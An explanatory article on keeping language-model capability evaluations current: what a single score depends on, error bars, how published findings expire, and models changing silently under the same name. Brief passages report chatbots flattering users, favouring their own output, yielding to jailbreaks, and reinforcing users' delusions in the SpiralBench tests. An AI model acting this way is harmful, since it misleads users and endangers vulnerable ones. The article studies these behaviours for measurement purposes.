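# Keeping capability evaluations of language models current, and sharing the code to rerun them

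## What a capability evaluation measures and how its result goes out of date

A capability evaluation is a test of what a language model can do. Someone gives the model a set of tasks and scores its answers, usually producing a single number. People test abilities as different as mathematical reasoning, legal reasoning and deception this way (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). Researchers distinguish capability from propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines as what a system tends to do. A model that can write a convincing phishing email but nearly always declines has the capability but not the propensity.

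Most capability evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation toolkit, or "harness", is the software that gives the tasks to the model, collects and scores the answers, and logs the run. Companies use the scores to choose products, and governments use them to judge risk. But each score applies to one version of a model on one date, and developers now release new versions every few weeks.

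In an invented example, a university group writes 200 chemistry questions with short numerical answers and tests a language model called Heron 2 on them in March 2026. The model gets 140 right, so the group publishes a score of 70%.

### Six things behind one number

It is natural to read that 70% as a property of Heron 2, the way a boiling point is a property of a liquid. But the group could have gotten a very different number out of the same model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends reading such a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", and for the chemistry test the sentence needs six parts:

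| What the score depends on | In the example |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | heron-2-2026-03-10 |
| Serving settings | the developer's own service, default randomness, at most 8,000 tokens per answer |
| Elicitation | a one-paragraph prompt, medium reasoning effort, no tools, one attempt |
| Tasks | all 200 questions, version 1.0 |
| Grader | a script that compares the text after "Answer:" with a key |
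| Date | March 14, 2026 |

A snapshot is one fixed build of a model, and its name usually contains a date. The developer in the example also offers a floating name, "heron-2", which it can point at a different build at any time. If the group had recorded only "heron-2", nobody could later tell which build scored 70%.

Serving settings cover how the provider's computers run the model. The easiest to overlook is the limit on answer length, which providers count in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. If the group had set the limit at 500 tokens and Heron 2 needed 1,000 to work through a hard question, the software would have cut the answer off before the final number, and the grader would have marked it wrong. Verma tested one unchanged model on the same school mathematics questions and got a score of 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. When several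 companies host the same open model, results also depend on which host is used. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, ranks the choice of host as the biggest source of variation in results.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, reasoning effort and scaffold that a tester uses to bring out a model's ability. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising reasoning effort alone increased one model's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems from 25.3% to 65.6%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can change which model looks best.

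This makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. If Heron 2 solves a problem by reasoning it through, it can solve that problem, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the prompt was poor. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a deliberately simple setup, presents its results as a conservative lower bound for a similar reason. The border between elicitation and serving settings is a bit arbitrary, since a length limit also restricts how long a model can reason. Where a tester draws the line matters little as long as the record includes both kinds of settings.

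Even the set of tasks can change. Suppose 20 of the hardest questions contain diagrams that fail to load, and the group leaves them out. If Heron 2 had gotten 4 of those right, its score becomes 136 out of 180, or 75.6%, but people will still call it the same test. Epoch AI notes a similar real case, in which OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known coding benchmark because of trouble with its infrastructure.

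The result also depends on the grader. When Heron 2 writes "0.50" where the key has "0.5", a strict script marks the answer wrong and a lenient one marks it right. Verma scored one set of saved answers with three different rules for picking out the final number and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a joint guide from bodies in nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same in every comparison. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse.

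The date of a run is useful because records of the other five elements are never perfect and outside testers can't see some changes. New models often launch with serving bugs that providers fix over time, as Epoch AI points out, so a score from launch week can differ from a later one even if the recorded settings are identical. Developers' own announcements tend to leave out far more than the date. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, a 2024 commentary, criticized laboratories for publishing scores without all the inputs that produced them.

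### How precise the score is

Even with all six elements fixed, 70% is an estimate. The usual measure of its precision is the standard error, which for questions marked right or wrong is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the chemistry test that gives √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = √0.00105, or about 0.032. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the conventional 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. A rival model with 75% would fall inside that range. Treating the two scores as independent, the gap would have to reach about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, though a question-by-question comparison on the same test can usually detect smaller gaps.

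The formula depends on Miller's assumption that the 200 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, so its interval applies to accuracy on chemistry questions of this type rather than on these 200. In *New Report*, the US standards institute NIST calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". The simple formula gives an interval that is too wide for the fixed set alone.

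The reason is that two sources of noise affect the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variation in scores into two parts, one from the model answering the same question differently each time and one from the choice of questions, and shows that their variances add up to the total. If the group repeats its test the next morning, it might get 143, and then 138 the day after. Averaging many runs reduces this variation, but not the variation from the choice of questions. Even if Heron 2 gave exactly the same answers every day and so scored 140 each time, a fresh set of 200 questions could easily produce 134 or 147.

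The formula also becomes unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If Heron 2 had answered all 200 questions correctly, the standard error would be zero, implying certainty about every chemistry question in the pool. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for a perfect score here would run from about 98.1% to 100%. At 70% the two methods barely differ. Related questions cause another problem. Five questions about each of 40 experiments would provide less independent evidence than 200 separate questions, so the true standard error would probably be larger.

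None of this accounts for mistakes in the setup. A faulty grader can shift a score by 20 points while the reported error bar is still 3.2 points.

### Four ways the result goes out of date

A result most often goes out of date because a newer model replaces the tested one. In June the developer releases Heron 3, which scores 88% on the same test under the same conditions. The March build still scores about 70%, but most users now use the new one, so "Heron gets almost a third of chemistry questions wrong" is no longer true for them. This can happen quickly. Queen and Zou (2026) retested published claims in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, and most had faded substantially or stopped holding within 15 months of publication.

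The tested model itself can also change. Suppose that in May the developer points the floating name, which the group used, at a new build. A rerun, which means running an existing evaluation again on the same model or a newer one, now gives 58%. The name, questions and grader are the same as in March, and the drop is too large to be due to chance. This is drift, a change over time in the behavior of a model served under an unchanged name. The developer could instead withdraw the March build. After this retirement, outsiders can no longer run it, and anyone who suspects that the group made an error can at best regrade the model's answers, if the group saved them. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points to developers who published scores for models that outsiders could never use.

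A test can also stop being informative even if the model hasn't changed. By autumn, the two best models on the market get 196 and 198 of the 200 questions right. That one-percentage-point gap is well within the noise. The test is now saturated, which means the best models score too close to the maximum for it to rank them.

A benchmark becomes less informative before models reach its maximum score. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. In a simplified model of that scale, the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a score of 50% on a hard mathematics benchmark determines a model's ability to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points.

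A test can also become unreliable when scores are middling. Suppose someone posts the 200 questions and answers on a public website, and a developer collects them with other web pages for training data. The next model scores 85%, partly because it memorized some of the answers. Test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it is hard to detect because the higher score looks like progress.

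The evaluation code can also go out of date. In October a student downloads the group's script and it crashes, because a library it relies on no longer includes a function. A change in scoring is worse than a crash because it can go unnoticed. Suppose the toolkit's maintainers make its number matching more lenient, so that "0.50" now counts as "0.5", and the same saved answers earn 148 marks instead of 140. The script runs without an error and prints 74%. Anyone who compares that with the published 70% will see a four-point improvement, even though the model's answers are the same.

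### Whether the score was right, and whether it still matters

Whether an old measurement was correct is a separate question from its claim currency, which is how far the conclusion still has support after the models and products around it have changed. People often confuse the two. The group's 70% may have been correct in March but useless to someone choosing a model in December. Or it may have been wrong from the start, because of a length limit that nobody checked, while the conclusion people drew from it ("double-check this model's chemistry") remains good advice for every model since.

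This distinction determines what a rerun can show. If the student tests Heron 3 and gets 88%, she has learned about Heron 3 but hasn't refuted the original result. If she tests the March snapshot with a longer length limit and gets 83%, she has found a flaw that was in the original setup from the start.

Whether a result goes out of date also depends a lot on how it is worded. The statement "This snapshot got 140 of these 200 questions right on March 14, with these settings" may be false, but it can't go out of date. A general conclusion drawn from the same evidence, such as "Language models are weak at chemistry", could be out of date before the end of the year.

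Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the exact evaluation code wherever possible, which solves some of these problems but not all. When Heron 3 comes out, the student can change one model name and get a new score by generating 200 answers. If the release also records the version of every library, she can tell a change in the grader from a change in the model. Rerunning the code can also reveal that the model behind a name has changed, but she can't test the earlier build once the developer has retired it. On a saturated test, the code will only reproduce a score that no longer distinguishes between models. Contamination may even get worse if the group posts the questions and answer key with the code, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private, though this makes the work harder to check.

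## How quickly published findings about language models stop holding

Rerunning old experiments on new models is the obvious way to find out how fast findings about language models go out of date, but it takes a lot of work, and only Queen and Zou did it among the four 2026 studies in this section. The other three used proxies that are easier to measure: how far the tested models trailed the best ones, how many days old they were when a paper appeared, and how soon researchers stopped using them. These proxies can show that a finding is worth retesting, but not that it has stopped being true.

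### Fifty well-known claims, tested again

Queen and Zou picked 50 widely cited claims and tested each one with the same setup on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. The panel includes large, small, open-weight (downloadable by anyone) and closed models. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and took its value at September 30, 2026.

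The claims come in different units, so the comparison uses a relative effect size:

e = effect on the trend line in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

The value e is the fraction of the effect reported in the paper that remains. A claim counts as expired when e is 0.2 or less.

One example is the claim that chatbots invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. If that percentage is the effect, the claim expires once the trend line falls to a fifth of it, or 11%. At 22%, e would be 0.4 and the claim would only have weakened. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a reference. Some other recent models still make up references, but the claim counts as expired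 because the verdict depends on the trend across the whole panel.

A finding can expire while the problem it describes remains. The original 55% rate of fake references has fallen enough for the finding to count as expired, but a student whose essay has one fake reference in ten is still in trouble.

| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
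| Weakened | 17 (34%) | giving in to jailbreaks, inventing names of software packages, some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | favoring one's own output when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the expired claims describe tasks with a right answer that older models got wrong. The claims that lasted are mostly about preferences and judgment, which makes sense, since a model can get better at arithmetic and still overrate its own writing. Some limits that Queen and Zou call structural fall in between, such as the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that "B is A". But this pattern doesn't reliably predict whether any single claim will last. Of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters, only three persisted or strengthened.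 For another claim, that models prefer abstracts written by AI, the fitted trend has reversed.

The percentages are imprecise. Even if the 50 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval for the expired share would run from about 31% to 58%. The counts by topic are too small to rank the topics (for example, five of nine reasoning claims expired). A single trend line also covers both small and large models, so a particular model's own result is more useful to a reader who uses that model.

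Reusing the original setup makes the comparison fair, but it changes what some results mean. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If attacks from an older paper work less well on a 2026 model, developers may have trained against those particular attacks, and new attacks might still work. "Weakened" is therefore stronger evidence about the old attacks than about jailbreaks in general.

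Repeating a highly cited study on the same model would also often show a smaller effect, because striking effects attract more citations and are sometimes partly luck. Queen and Zou include reproduction checks, which are the right way to catch this. Luck can't explain a drop from 55% to almost nothing, but an effect that has "weakened" to 70% of its original size might not have changed at all.

### How far behind the tested models are

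A claim about language models can be out of date on the day it is published. Stephen Turner's blog post discusses one example, Queen and Zou (2026), which appeared in PLOS One in April 2026. In that study, doctoral students consistently beat generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation. Turner does not object to the study's design. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so most of the work probably dates from 2024 or 2025.

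In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a large catalog of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with words such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a number. They then placed the models on the ECI, Epoch AI's single capability scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing, minus that of the best model the paper tested.

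Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median paper trailed the best available model by 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). About one paper in six tested the best model available, while a quarter trailed it by more than 16.7 points.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points per publication year. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers used improved about two-thirds as fast.

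Gringras and Salahshoor split the problem into temporal lag, tier lag and unreported configuration. Temporal lag means that the tested model is older than the best one at the time of testing. Tier lag means that the same family already had a stronger model, released within 90 days of the tested one. For example, a paper might test GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. Unreported configuration means that the paper leaves out settings readers need, such as whether the model had tools or could reason before answering.

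The median tier lag is 12.63 points across 4,014 papers, but this figure is fragile. Only papers with a stronger sibling model qualify, so it can't be zero. Also, 2,588 of the papers involve one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair just outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

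Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts specify whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and the odds of this rise each year.

### What the guessed test dates do to the headline

Identifying the best model at the time of testing requires knowing when the testing took place, but only 877 (18.4%) of the 4,757 full texts that gave usable results include a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the tested model's release date if that was later.

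This guess has a large effect on the answer. The best available model improves by about one point a month, so every extra month of assumed delay makes the competition weaker and the gap smaller. They reran the analysis with other delays:

| Assumed delay before publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (headline) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
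| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the date doesn't have to be guessed, and the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure.

One explanation is that 180 days is too short. If papers typically take about a year to come out, the headline figure should be near 3.8, which matches the papers with known dates quite well. But the 365-day figure of 3.83 is probably too low. Nobody can test a model before its release, so the rule moves the assumed test date for 5,359 papers to the day their model came out. Hardly anyone tests a model that early, and that is when it was least likely to be behind.

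The other explanation is that the 746 papers are unusual. Medical papers state a test date far more often than coding papers (28% against 5%). The full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and papers from 2024 have a median gap of 2.21 points, compared with 14.01 for papers from 2025 on. Authors who state the date may also choose their models more carefully, though that is a guess. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the typical gap at the time of testing could be from about 3.5 to 10 points, and it is above zero under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

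The uncertainty matters less than it seems to for readers of these papers, though. They want to know how far behind a result is on the day it appears, and publication dates are known. The zero-delay row comes close to measuring this, and its gap of 14.84 points is the largest in the table. The guess mostly affects how much of the gap is attributed to the choice of model and how much to slow publication.

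Gringras and Salahshoor make a second guess that is harder to avoid. They treat the main model as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 1,897 papers that call it only "ChatGPT", with no version. Assuming instead that these papers used the best OpenAI model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers the overall median to 2.21. Dropping every paper that mentions an unversioned ChatGPT gives a median of 7.49. In the 189 cases they could check because the full text named the version, the GPT-3.5 assumption made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none, although putting the real versions into those papers left the median at 10.45.

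The same guess inflates the audit's count of papers from 2025 and early 2026 whose main model is GPT-3.5 or older. The count is 995, but only 207 of those papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest just say "ChatGPT".

### Which claims age with the model

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audits 40 records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report. It defines a record's model age as the number of days from the release of the newest model the record names to the record's own appearance. This measure doesn't use test dates or capability scales.

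The newest model tested in each paper had a median age of 281 days at publication, with a range from 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which suggests that slow journal publication causes most of the delay, though not all of it. One paper in the audit came out three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested no model less than 455 days old. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one tested model family already had a public successor, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

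These numbers describe only the 40 papers in the sample. Iacono chose them for variety rather than at random, found candidates with the help of an AI system, and coded them alone. All 40 tested an OpenAI model, which may be partly due to the search method. Counting only the newest model in each paper also makes papers whose main experiment used an older one look more current than they were. Still, the result is roughly similar to the larger audit's. At 12.5 points a year, a model that was the best at its release would be about 9.6 points behind after 281 days.

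The paper more usefully separates model age, which describes a whole study, from claim currency, which describes each claim in it. A 500-day-old study can still be the best evidence on the system it tested. A three-week-old benchmark result can already mislead if the scaffold used to produce it wasn't reported, or if it is presented as a fact about "AI".

Days are also a crude measure of distance. Iacono points out that two models of the same age may have very different numbers of successors, and that search, memory and tools can change around a model that keeps its name. The audit didn't measure either of these. It does offer a classification of claims by how quickly they are likely to date:

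| Type of claim | Examples | Expected sensitivity to new models |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can't do this" | high after a major successor or a change of scaffold |
| Behavior of a deployed product | refusals, tool use, speed, cost | high whenever the product or its policies change |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | kinds of mistakes, effects of prompt wording, habits of AI judges | varies, since a pattern can outlast the score |
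| Effects on people and institutions | trust, learning, changes in workflow | often lower, though the model is still part of what people experienced |

Iacono calls this a proposal and hasn't tested it, but the 50 retested claims give it some support. Most of the expired claims are capability failures, as the first row would predict. The habits of AI judges changed in opposite directions, with their preference for their own output strengthening and their preference for longer answers weakening. The verdicts that Queen and Zou describe are about how models behave, not what happens to their users, so the last row still rests mostly on judgment.

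One study can support several types of claim. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study, led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The team prompted GPT-3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Haiku and similar models, many of which were outdated by the time of the article. A finding that these models gave particular bad replies belongs in the second row and could change with the next release. An argument that nobody holds chatbots accountable the way licensing boards do therapists would not depend on the model version. A reader who dismisses the whole study because its models are outdated would also dismiss any argument of that kind.

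### How fast researchers move to new models

Old findings would do less harm if everyone kept using the models they describe. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures how long scientists keep using a model. It follows 62 models released from 2019 to 2023 through 108,514 papers that cite them, up to the end of 2025. A language model sorted the citing sentences into background mentions and actual use, and 22,504 papers were classified as using a model.

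Two measures describe how a model's use in papers rises and falls. Time-to-peak is the model's age when the number of papers using it per year is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around that peak when yearly use is at least half the maximum. If a model peaks at 100 papers a year, its lifespan starts when use reaches 50 and ends when it drops below 50. Because each model is compared with its own peak, a niche model and a famous one can have the same lifespan.

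Trišović estimated each model's time-to-peak and lifespan by fitting a parabola to its yearly counts, then regressed the logarithm of each measure on release year. The slope for time-to-peak is −0.318, and since e^−0.318 is about 0.73, time-to-peak is 27% shorter with each later release year. Lifespan is 23% shorter with each later release year. Model size, openness and architecture explain little once the regression includes release year.

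Trišović leaves out models that were still gaining users at the end of 2025, because they have no peak yet. This could bias the result. If many recent models were left out, the recent ones that remained would be those that faded early, and careers would seem to be getting shorter even if they weren't. But only three models were still rising, compared with 57 that had a clear peak, and three are too few to produce a 27% yearly decline.

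A related bias is harder to dismiss. Nobody can observe a peak at age four in a model with three years of data. The table gives the average peak for each release year, with calendar dates worked out by adding the peak age to January of that year:

| Release year | Years of data | Age at peak (years) | Calendar date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | spring 2023 |
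| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | late 2023 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | mid-2024 |

In every row, the peak falls near the middle of the available data, which is a bit suspicious. The fit for the 2023 models doesn't reduce that suspicion, because a parabola can pass exactly through any three yearly counts.

Trišović checked for this by requiring more years of data, which removes the newest models. The yearly reduction in time-to-peak fell from 27% with a two-year minimum to 24% with three years and 18% with four. Trišović argues that an artifact would have fallen close to zero, which the effect clearly didn't. But the effect did shrink by a third, as the bias predicts, and the remaining models still have unequal amounts of data. The 18% figure therefore seems safer to quote than the 27%.

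Comparing models at the same age avoids the problem of the missing years. Two and a half years after release, the 2019 models were on average still gaining users, while the 2023 models were already losing them, so some of the shortening is real.

The decline in time-to-peak may not continue. The average peaks for all five release years fall within about 18 months of each other (last column of the table), roughly as expected if ChatGPT and its rivals drew researchers away from all older models at about the same time. In that case, the 2019 models took so long to peak mainly because they came out long before that shift, and the trend reflects one big event rather than a steady acceleration. If the shift were the entire explanation, time-to-peak would drop by a full year with each release year. It actually dropped by 2.5 years over four, so the shift might explain a good part of the trend but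 not all of it. The sample stops at models from 2023, so projecting the yearly rate forward to the models of 2026 would be unwise.

Reaching peak use a year or two after release is also fairly slow when new versions appear every few weeks. In the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor collected, GPT-4 was the most common main model from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025. GPT-4o took over in the last quarter of 2025, about 17 months after its release, and still led in early 2026. The evidence suggests that researchers switch models more quickly than they used to but have still fallen further behind the newest ones.

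### Old results and famous failures

An old result isn't necessarily wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor and Iacono both say. This is a much bigger problem for the studies of model age than for the retest. A reader can't tell from a ten-point gap whether a better model would have changed a paper's conclusion, and 11 of the 50 retested claims persisted or grew stronger on much newer models. Knowing that a study used an old model therefore isn't enough to tell whether its finding still holds.

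But the objection applies only to claims about the specific models tested. About half of the abstracts in the larger audit draw conclusions about AI in general. Those conclusions cover later models too, so it is fair to test them on those models.

A more serious objection is that Queen and Zou retested widely cited claims, many of which are about failures. Famous failures are close to a worst case for durability, because developers hear about them and can train against them, and a model that fails completely can only improve. A finding that a model *can* do something hardly ever expires in this way, because later models can usually do it too. If the sample had been 50 published successes, the share that had expired might have been close to zero, so 44% isn't an estimate for the whole literature.

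Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker or older models than papers with positive ones, which could have explained why negative findings stop holding. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, though the labels for positive and negative conclusions were somewhat noisy.

How much the selection matters depends on how the number will be used. Estimating the share of all findings about language models that still hold would require retesting papers drawn at random, perhaps from the 18,574 in the larger audit, and none of these four studies attempted that. But some decisions rest on well-known failures, as when a university bans chatbots from literature searches because they invent references. For those decisions, widely cited claims are the right ones to sample, and most of the 50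 had faded or expired.

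## Models that change under the same name or are withdrawn

When Queen and Zou retested old claims, they could tell the old and new models apart by name. That can be impossible if a company changes a model without renaming it, and if the company withdraws a model, there may be no old version left to test. Both problems exist because most testers don't have the model itself and instead send questions to a company's computers.

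### From a model name to an answer

In the invented chemistry test, the group's script reaches Heron 2 through an API, the channel that lets programs rather than people send requests to a model. Each request contains a model name, a question and perhaps a few settings. Several things then happen on the provider's side before an answer comes back:

| Stage | What the tester controls | What the provider can change |
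|---|---|---|
| Name | whether to use a dated snapshot or a floating name | the build behind a floating name |
| Routing | usually nothing | which of several models gets the question |
| Default settings | any setting the script states outright | reasoning effort, randomness, tools and hidden instructions, wherever the script leaves them blank |
| Running the model | nothing | the hardware and the numerical precision |
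| Filtering | nothing | which answers a safety filter blocks or replaces |

Providers usually disclose when a model name points to a changing version. Google Cloud documents an "auto-updated alias" for its Gemini models, which switches to the newest stable version as soon as there is one. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI describes the name gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Anyone who tests under such a name can expect the model to change, but may not find out when it does.

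The changes in the other rows are harder to detect from outside. Kirgis and colleagues list several ways in which ChatGPT and its supposed API equivalent could differ, including extra training, hidden instructions, tools, filters and quantization (rounding the numbers inside a model so that it costs less to run). OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this router handles API requests. A researcher could therefore test GPT-4o through the API while distressed ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o were talking to a different model.

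Using a dated model name resolves only the first row. Testers can resolve much of the third by stating every setting in their script instead of accepting the defaults. For the rest, they have to trust the provider.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first widely known case dates from July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied, and the paper seemed to confirm their suspicion.

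The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at the data and replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always said "no" would have scored zero. They gave both versions 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. For 19,997, the March version correctly listed every divisor it needed to try, then called the number prime without trying any of them.

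They explain that a model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first round of training, which the company doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training that shapes how the model responds, happens regularly. It can easily change which way a model guesses without changing what it can do. They similarly criticized the paper's coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its programs and didn't check whether the programs were correct.

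Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper and used 500 primes and 500 composites:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, revised version | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, revised version | 49.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's June score is what a model would get by answering "composite" nearly every time, and GPT-4 gave that answer for 98.7% of the numbers. (The paper reports 99.7%, an error in adding its own two figures.) The March score of 84.0% looks more like real skill, which would contradict the claim that the March version was also guessing.

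But the two tests used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, both above 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version's 84% is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 looked only at the last digit.

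The June version also stopped writing out its steps, which is harder to dismiss. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. In March, telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, while in June the instruction made no difference. The revised paper also tests GPT-4 on counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval, a task in which guessing "prime" or "composite" can't play a role. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

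Even this doesn't demonstrate a loss of capability, because we don't know how well the June version would have done if it had written out its steps. To establish a loss, someone would have had to find a prompt that got it to do so, and then show that it still did worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) likewise later said in a talk that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that some prompts now needed slight changes to get the model to use the capability.

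That does little to help a company whose product depended on the old prompt. Willison (2023), a programmer, doubted that GPT-4 had become worse but thought the lack of release notes might matter more, because developers were building software on a platform that changed every few months without explanation.

### The same name, two months apart

Everyone in the GPT-4 dispute could run both versions because OpenAI offered the March and June snapshots under dated names. When a model is offered only under a name that always refers to the current version, evaluators who suspect a change can no longer run the old version to check.

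Kirgis and colleagues encountered this problem with gpt-5-chat-latest on SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a trusting user who drifts into delusions or conspiracy theories over 20 turns. A grader then counts the chatbot's harmful responses (such as reinforcing a delusion) and helpful ones (such as suggesting outside help), weighted by strength. In the original SpiralBench results from mid-August 2025, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one. In early October, under the same model name and with the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior. The paper describes the October imbalance as about as large as August's, but the human graders' scores for October give a ratio of only about 2.6 to 1.

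Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a difference between the August and October setups could have produced some of the change. But chatgpt-4o-latest behaved about the same in both months. A change in the simulated user or the grader should have affected both models, so a new build behind the GPT-5 name is the most likely explanation. The test measures propensity, but a capability score obtained under that name would have the same weakness, because nobody could repeat it later.

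Two tests can show that something changed, but not when it changed or for how long. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, took daily measurements instead. For 30 days from September 13, 2026, five chatbot configurations judged the long-term effects of the same 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, twice a day, through the ordinary chat apps. Three of the services changed during the month:

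- Mistral's app moved to a new system on September 27. The most visible signs were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. The model's average confidence in its judgments of the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on them became almost three times as long.
- Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as the end of its training data. On six days it said August 2026, and on those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested.
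- Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral judgments on five days between September 15 and 21. At its highest effort setting, the share of actions with a score of zero rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. This ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

The Opus episode showed up only in the judgments themselves, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it. Picking out the five odd days after seeing the data may exaggerate how unusual they were. The statistical test therefore compares all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, and 11 of the 12 measures still differ significantly.

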